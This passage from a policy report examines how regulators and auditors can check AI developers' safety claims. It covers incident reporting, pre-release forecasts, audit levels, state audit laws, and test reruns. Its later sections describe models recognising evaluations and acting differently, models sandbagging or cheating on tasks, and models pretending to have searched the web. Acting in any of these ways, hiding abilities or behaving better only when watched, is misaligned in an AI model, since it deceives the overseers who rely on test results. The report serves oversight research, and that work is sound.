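*Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. An AI developer could similarly describe a disallowed answer as a "policy inconsistency" and keep it out of the count.

A regulator can measure the reporting rate by searching more thoroughly for the same events. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops, comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 doses used. A random sample of sessions could serve as the active study for fairly common failures, but not for those that occur once in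 a million sessions. For claim B, a government laboratory could instead bypass the filter 50 times on the public product and check how many of those sessions appeared in the developer's count. If only five did, the developer was probably missing most other bypasses too, and perhaps an even larger share of those by criminals who hide their tracks.

### Forecasts made before release

Researchers at OpenAI have gone furthest in linking claims made before release to what happens afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), they took real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another AI model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers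 used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. Their data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The forecasts were informative but rough, usually falling within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the forecasts were right about the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

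The team also compared its forecasts with a simpler one, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not overall, mainly because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering might reduce.

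Williams and colleagues describe such an evaluation as "a checkable forecast", and a regulator could ask developers to file one before each release. Developers would have to state whether each figure is a best estimate or an upper limit. Claim B is an upper limit, so 14 events in 5 million sessions contradict it. A best estimate of one per million, with a fivefold margin of error, would allow up to 25 events in the same number of sessions.

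The method isn't yet sensitive enough for claim B. The team planned to look for new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 30 per million conversations, 30 times the rate in the claim. Their data also excluded business accounts, the coding product Codex, users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, and temporary chats, which people seeking help with weapons might well prefer.

All the researchers worked at OpenAI, and outsiders can't inspect the private conversations used to check the forecasts. An independent group could still use public chats to publish a rough forecast for a new model. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The group would still need the developer's data to find out whether its forecast was right.

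### What incidents can't test

One well-documented incident can refute a claim that a model can't do something. Anthropic describes criminals who took more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A developer who had claimed that its model couldn't help with large-scale data theft would have trouble explaining a similar case. But incidents can't confirm claim A's 3 successes in 10 attempts, because attackers don't publish their failures. Claims C and D are easier to contradict. If an internal agent damages another company's systems and its session is missing from the monitoring log, claim C is false. Claim D is also false if the company knew that the damage met the legal definition of a reportable incident.

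An ability that nobody has used won't show up in incident reports. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have prevented misuse, but attackers may also have had less access to the models or escaped detection. Williams and colleagues face a related problem, since old conversations may not reveal the risks of a tool that earlier models didn't have.

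Counting failures also doesn't work for rare catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. There is even less real-world data on disasters that would kill many people. If ten developers each ran frontier models for three years without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the risk below 10% per developer per year. Most of those years would involve weaker models than the next one. Few people would consider a 10% risk acceptable, and waiting for better data would mean waiting until a catastrophe happened.

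Near misses could provide earlier warnings, as they do in other high-risk industries. Kolt and colleagues found that public incident databases left out near misses. The AI Incident Database's definition does include "near harm" events, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI.

Even after a serious harm, investigators may struggle to trace it to a particular model. In its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI warns that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. According to Anthropic, another attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the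 developer's account records would have pointed to the wrong customer.

Identifying the model used in an incident doesn't show how much it contributed. OpenAI gave the Russian operation in its October report the highest severity rating it had yet given an operation it disrupted. But according to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. They might have caused the same harm with an ordinary word processor. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack, but it can't observe how the same attackers would have done without AI.

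## The case for outside auditors with access to company records

An internal agent session that nobody monitors usually does no damage, so it leaves no victim, malware or news story. Rerunning an evaluation wouldn't reveal it either. The evidence for or against claim C, that the invented company monitored all such sessions, is in the company's job records, monitor settings and internal messages, and in its engineers' memories. Checking the claim therefore requires someone from outside who can examine those records and interview the engineers.

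Random inspection of the logs would find some of the gaps. An auditor who can also read configurations and question staff can find out how the gaps arose. If the monitor's settings list four computing clusters but the company owns five, the auditor can ask whoever set up the fifth. That person may have forgotten to connect it to the monitor. But a message proposing to leave the cluster unconnected until after a product launch would suggest that the false claim was not an honest mistake.

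*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by Miles Brundage of the institute AVERI, argues more broadly for examining whole companies. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so outsiders who test only the public chatbot may miss the riskiest system. Relaxing a filter or adding a tool can also make an earlier test result misleading, even if the model hasn't changed. And a well-defended product is weak evidence that the company guards its research well. The paper notes that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

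### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its models and working methods against the standards that apply. Auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both. Claim C needs verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Deciding whether the company's monitoring is good enough requires evaluating it against a standard.

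Audits differ in how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor must accept without checking. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Use of several model versions with safeguards on or off, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says |
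| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more. Partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, computing and decision records, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models, detailed logs and internal safety communications, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
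| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

The two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but only the upper two are meant to catch deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor would read the invented company's monitoring policy, ask staff whether they follow it, and probably hear that they do. The auditor would not learn about the unconnected cluster unless somebody mentioned it. An AAL-2 auditor would compare computing records with the monitoring log and should find the gap. If the company had kept the cluster out of its records, auditors would need the compute accounting of AAL-3 to find it, which means tracking all the company's computing power and checking whether the company used it as described.

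The paper concludes that auditing in its full sense did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They usually examined a model only once and focused far more on what it could do than on how the company made decisions. Confidential contracts set the terms, which the public rarely saw. The paper describes AAL-1 as achievable now and recommends it for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It predicts that AAL-2 will become practical by mid-2026 if companies invest in protecting their secrets during audits. Its dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 are guesses that depend on heavy investment.

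Several of the listed authors work at organisations that test AI models or other products, such as METR and UL Solutions, and would probably get more work if audits became common. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendations. The description of the levels is still useful, because it requires auditors to state their assumptions.

### An audit of claim C

Suppose an auditor working at roughly AAL-2 checks claim C for the last quarter.

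The auditor first defines what the claim means and gets the company to agree before anyone looks at the data. A session is any run in which a model can use tools on the company's systems, and any helper agents the model starts count as part of the same session. "Monitored" means that software stored a complete transcript and a person read it within seven days. If the company replies that it only meant storage, the auditor can report a result for each meaning.

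The auditor then needs a full list of sessions from a source other than the monitor. The computing clusters' job records provide one, but only for the clusters the auditor knows about. To find any others, the auditor checks the company's list of clusters against the finance department's records of hardware purchases and cloud bills, since even a forgotten cluster costs money. The accounts show five clusters, and their job records contain 400 agent sessions.

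An automated search finds stored transcripts for 392 of the sessions. The other 8, which all ran on the fifth cluster, have none. The auditor also starts a harmless session on every cluster and checks whether it appears in the monitoring log. This test takes a few minutes and confirms that four connections work, but only on that day, so it can't replace the records for the quarter.

Checking whether anyone read the transcripts takes longer. The auditor draws 60 of the 392 at random, traces each one to its review record, and compares the reviewer's notes with what the agent did. Three of the records look wrong. One session crashed before the agent had done anything, so there was nothing to read. For another, the reviewer filed the notes under the wrong session number. In the third, the reviewer approved a three-hour session nine seconds after opening it.

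To check whether the nine-second review is part of a pattern, the auditor searches all 392 records for reviews under a minute and finds five more, all by the same person. In an interview, the reviewer says they were clearing a backlog before the end of the quarter. The auditor asks who else knew and reads the messages between the reviewer and their manager.

Claim C is false under either meaning. Eight of the 400 sessions had no transcript and six had sham reviews, so at least 14 went unmonitored. The auditor can also calculate an upper limit from its random sample of 60, which contained one sham review. If 29 or more of the 392 sessions with transcripts had sham reviews, a sample of that size would contain one or none less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that at most 28 sessions had sham reviews and, including the eight without transcripts, that at most 36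 sessions, or 9%, went unmonitored. This calculation excludes the five sham reviews found through targeted checks because the auditor didn't choose those sessions at random.

The auditor should also state what it assumed without checking, mainly that nobody had altered the job records and that the finance records were complete. If an employee ran agents on a personal cloud account, those runs would not appear in either set of records.

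The same visit could settle much of the rest of the specimen report. For claim A, the auditor could check the run logs to see whether the company tried four harnesses before reporting 3 successes in 10. The paper lists cherry-picked results among the problems an AAL-2 audit can detect. For claim D, that there was no reportable incident, the auditor can read the tickets and ask security staff about events that never became tickets. Claim B remains difficult because, although the auditor can check how the company counts disallowed answers, confirming the rate would still require examining millions of sessions.

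### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Published outside reviews have so far dealt mostly with judgements about risk. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR also read a draft internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

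METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages. METR also assessed how much the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material. Only someone who has read the hidden text can judge whether a redaction is material, so an outside reviewer can give readers some assurance that the redactions don't conceal anything important.

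METR broadly agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning, according to PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. Its concerns included that evaluation awareness might weaken the evidence that the model was well behaved, and that the model might have misbehaved undetected. An AI-written summary is a weak source for the details of a technical disagreement, but both concerns are about how far Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusion, not whether the company said anything false.

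In May 2026, METR published a review of another Anthropic report's section on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. As before, it produced an original and an updated review and expected the public report to change. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists among its evidence five passages redacted from the public version. METR tries to mark every conclusion that rests on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they can't check.

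The revisions suggest that a developer will change a report while an outsider is examining it, though they don't show how many of the changes METR prompted. In these reviews, METR tested Anthropic's own argument using documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. If Anthropic had wrongly believed that it monitored every session, this kind of review would probably have repeated the mistake.

METR later worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before. The process had no established template. METR wants the whole industry to accept periodic outside assessments of the risks from using AI internally, but these four companies took part voluntarily.

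### What the law provides

*Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors under public supervision, on the grounds that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. American lawmakers have moved towards this model at different speeds.

California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state's Government Operations Agency designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it expressly doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Its companion law, AB 1405, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting covered audits. Covered audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a check of claim C would probably qualify if the company had promised in its safety framework to monitor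 internal agents.

Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's account of both laws. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. SB 813 also gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for an audit, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive.

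On September 18, 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadline for the IVO criteria up from January 2028 to May 2027. The order also gave the agency until November 16, 2026, to recommend whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and verify the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

Illinois goes further with the first law in the United States to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement begins in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer hires and pays the auditor, and must give it all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what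 the developer has published. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and obeyed a ban on false statements much like California's. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and describe its own methods.

A developer could still pass an Illinois audit even if claim C is false. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and lists material deviations, so a developer that monitored 386 of 400 sessions might well pass despite claiming to have monitored all of them. The state also sees less than the auditor. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but may redact it, and the act entitles the attorney general and the state's emergency agency only to a redacted copy, so they would be relying on the auditor's word about the rest.

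The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two separate kinds of check. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need licensed IVOs to assess whether their frameworks and practices are adequate. Adequate means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which cannot be determined from logs alone. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short of that standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

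The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards out of the statute. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws and drops the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. Those protections matter for audits too, because an engineer who fears dismissal is less likely to tell an auditor about an unconnected cluster. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The White House accord on AI of September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty to be audited.

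### Cost, trade secrets and missing standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even for the smallest company that counts as large in Illinois or California, $1 million is only about 0.2% of annual revenue. Supervising auditors also costs public money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill.

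These sums are small compared with what developers spend on training models. A shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle, since auditors probably have to recruit from the same pool as the developers. To save some effort, SB 813 directs the state to accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements.

The risk to confidential information is a more serious objection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that companies have complained about the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the federal bill. An auditor's laptop gives spies another target, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Other industries manage similar risks. Before a merger, for instance, companies let a "clean team" read confidential files and keep its members out of decisions where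 that knowledge would create a conflict. The Illinois law lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. OpenMined has tested its privacy tool, PySyft, with Anthropic and AISI as a way to run evaluations without revealing either side's material to the other, but so far only on small systems outside live products.

How much an auditor needs to see also depends on the claim. The audit of claim C used job records, monitor settings, review records and transcripts, but did not need the model's weights or training data. The transcripts might reveal unreleased research, so the company could reasonably insist that the auditor read them on site. But strict limits make the audit harder to check. If the auditor can't take any documents off site, it has little to show a court that doubts its findings, and a registered auditor in California would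 struggle to keep supporting documents for ten years.

The lack of agreed standards is the hardest objection to answer. In its review of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that third-party audits and several of the blueprint's other main requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist for frontier AI. Two competent firms could examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions about whether its safeguards are adequate.

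California plans to develop criteria through working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO could propose its own measures for the government to approve, and would lose its licence if new technology made those measures obsolete. Neither approach will produce a tested standard quickly.

Auditors can check facts without waiting for a safety standard. For example, matching job records to a monitoring log is ordinary audit work and requires only a definition of "monitored". The lack of a standard becomes a problem when auditors judge a developer against a framework it wrote itself. A company that promises to read every transcript within seven days can fail its audit, while another with the same logs can pass because it promised only to monitor "as appropriate".

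## Does a repeated test measure what was claimed?

A test result depends partly on how the model behaves, which doesn't affect whether an auditor can match job records to a monitoring log. Supporters of independent reruns consider them the strongest evidence a regulator can get about a measured result, because the checker runs the test and counts the successes itself. Sceptics reply that a rerun can repeat the developer's error, and that a model that recognises the test can mislead both the developer and the checker.

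Suppose a regulator reruns the test behind claim A and also gets 3 successes in 10 attempts. That is fairly good evidence that the hypothetical company didn't make up its figure. It is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because the results would still agree if something distorted both tests the same way.

| Cause | How it could distort both results for claim A |
|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises the simulated network and acts differently than it would on a real one |
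| Deliberate underperformance | The model could succeed more often but holds back |
| Weak elicitation | Neither team gives the model the tools or prompts it needs |
| Seen questions | The model learned the solution in training |
| A different version | Both teams test an earlier version than the one customers use |

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised the official emissions test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software tracked signals including the position of the steering wheel, the speed,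 how long the engine had run and the air pressure. A second laboratory that followed the official procedure would have got the same clean result.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels, a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5. The road results didn't match the laboratory results. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, this work prompted the state and federal investigations, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after the Board and the EPA demanded an explanation. It later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for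 such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

A checker can therefore learn a lot by varying conditions that shouldn't affect the result. Turning the steering wheel shouldn't multiply an engine's emissions at the same speed and load. If it does, the software is probably reacting to the test. A regulator of AI developers could likewise keep a task the same, change only the details that suggest a test, and compare the results.

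The parallel is imperfect because Volkswagen designed its software to cheat, and the software always made the cars look cleaner than they were. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and this can make them look better or worse than they are.

### Models that recognise a test

Models distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and scored their guesses from 0.5 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect). The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where human reviewers scored 0.996. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 of them from evaluations. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more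 test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed-model families did best.

These scores measure how well a model can classify transcripts when asked, not how often it thinks about tests unprompted, and they are reliable only if the model answers honestly. They also depend on which transcripts are used. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more lifelike, and the identity of the writer accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations.

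Awareness of being tested can also rise during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise in voiced awareness from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) for evidence that reasoning about tests emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from training on capabilities. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

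Several experiments suggest that models look safer when they are aware of being tested. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Apollo researchers found that models can take fewer covert actions when they reason about a test, and more when that reasoning is removed. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding one sentence that told the model the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but barely changed it for Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

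In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it didn't. This is weaker evidence, because an especially obvious hazard might both look like a test and discourage unsafe behaviour. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that the test's designers wanted it to go ahead with a hazardous pour, and did so. The study found no systematic influence of test awareness on outcomes.

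Models can also behave less safely in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in a safety test with similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across while working. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warning for one of those instructions.

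Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The study covered only six models, and the test and real situations matched only approximately. Still, the intervention makes a causal effect much more plausible than the guesses alone would.

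*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains how the error can go either way. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do in reality, while one that recognises a test of its conduct may behave unusually well. For claim A, belief in a simulation could make the model attack more readily. In other settings, awareness seems to matter little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A regulator therefore has to measure the effect for each model and test rather than apply a standard correction.

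### Models that underperform

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might hide those abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers that a person could instruct a model to sandbag, or that a model could choose to, for instance to improve its chances of deployment, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

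In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) examined whether testers would notice models deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which it trained to underperform on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

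Training on one correct demonstration of a task from the test was enough to bring the sandbagging models up to full performance. But it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. But a model that reasons openly about holding back may be easier to catch than one trained to do it silently. Their tests also had clear correct answers, unlike a long attack on a network.

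*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a check that neuropsychologists use on people who may be feigning an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 40 questions with four options each will guess about ten correctly, and will get three or fewer only about 0.5% of the time. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The check failed on small language models told to underperform, because they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looks for that preference by shuffling the options, but warns that a more sophisticated model might not show it. Neither check would help with claim A, because a model that can't break into the network already gets the lowest possible score, zero.

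The honest models that improved after training are an example of weak elicitation, because the ordinary test had understated what they could do. If the invented company and the regulator use the same basic agent, both may report 3 successes where a better-equipped attacker would get 6. Automated testers have the same problem. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an AI auditor brings out in another model can depend on the background material the auditor receives. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions understated some models' ability to recognise when they were being tested, by up to 0.08 on the study's scale.

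The higher score is the better estimate of a model's ability whether the lower one came from sandbagging or poor testing, so the regulator can judge the danger without knowing which it was. The cause matters if the regulator wants to punish someone, since a company that trained its model to fail has done something very different from one that used a weak prompt.

### Seen questions and faulty scoring

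A test can also give wrong results to everyone who runs it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software-repair problems from 12 public code projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the scoring software required a detail that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, it checked for features that the problem hadn't mentioned. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every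 other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The fault rate among the remaining 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3.

Some models passed the faulty problems anyway, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per problem. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. This proves the models were exposed to some of the answers, but a regulator can't tell from it how many points that exposure added to each score.

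The faulty scoring lowered results, while answers the models had already seen raised them, and rerunning the test would repeat both errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. New, private questions would avoid the problem of memorised answers. To find and fix bad scoring, a regulator needs people who can read each problem, judge whether a rejected answer was really wrong, and correct the scoring rule before anyone reruns the test.

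### An accurate result for the wrong version

Outside testers often have to start before a model is finished. Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, according to a system card passage that Ivanov quotes in a forum post. Anthropic released the model in February. Ivanov adds that Apollo said it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), partly because the model recognised tests so readily.

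Further training after the test can change the result, as can a new filter or tool. A regulator can check whether the model has changed since the test with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The company would record the hash with each test result and again on the servers that customers use. It would have to record its filters, tools and standing instructions separately. An auditor would also have to confirm that the servers calculate the hash from the files they run, since a company could otherwise copy the expected code.

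### What deeper access adds

Li and colleagues treat voiced awareness as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Access to a model's internal activity can help find unvoiced awareness. Researchers train a probe, a simple statistical tool, to detect patterns associated with deception or with being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readouts linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the system card gives little information about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether to trust the model more or less.

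Researchers can measure that change by steering the model, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity while it runs. They can run the same test with awareness suppressed and compare the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which the effect of steering varied in both size and direction between models. Steering can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways, so a checker would compare its effect with that of an equally strong change to an irrelevant pattern. Probes alone are less convincing. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, they correctly indicated sandbagging in one model but also falsely flagged the honest models because of their odd behavior.

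Fine-tuning access, which lets an outsider train the model further, would help more with claim A. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself to remove possible sandbagging, because training on other tasks didn't work. For this training, the regulator would need an expert to produce a correct demonstration of the simulated attack, which the laboratory would have to guard. The developer could run the training on its own servers without handing over the weights, but it would then see what the regulator was testing.

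*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether models tend to sandbag. Researchers gave models a harmless test, told them it stood in for a test of dangerous abilities, and reinforced the idea by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. They then checked whether each model failed questions it had previously answered correctly. Because the instructions also gave the models a motive to fail, the experiment can show that a model is prone to sandbagging but not that it sandbagged in an earlier test.

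Unannounced tests mainly guard against manipulation by the developer. If a regulator sends prompts through ordinary customer accounts, the company can't easily prepare a special version of the model for the test. The model may still detect the test from its content. This approach suits claim B, about disallowed answers, much better than claim A, because the public product has its safeguards on.

Making tests resemble real use removes some of the clues that a model is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that replaying real conversations with a new model, as Williams and colleagues did, brings its awareness of being tested close to the level in ordinary traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were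 similar except in evaluations where users tried to talk the model out of its safeguards, because Beam sometimes remarked on the attempt. A regulator could ask for this comparison alongside every safety result, although it misses awareness that the model doesn't mention.

However, a setting that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next, as Infobae reports from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). Even a replayed conversation can look artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. OpenAI found more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A fully realistic test of cyber attacks would also need real targets, and AISI's agents have already harmed some by accident.

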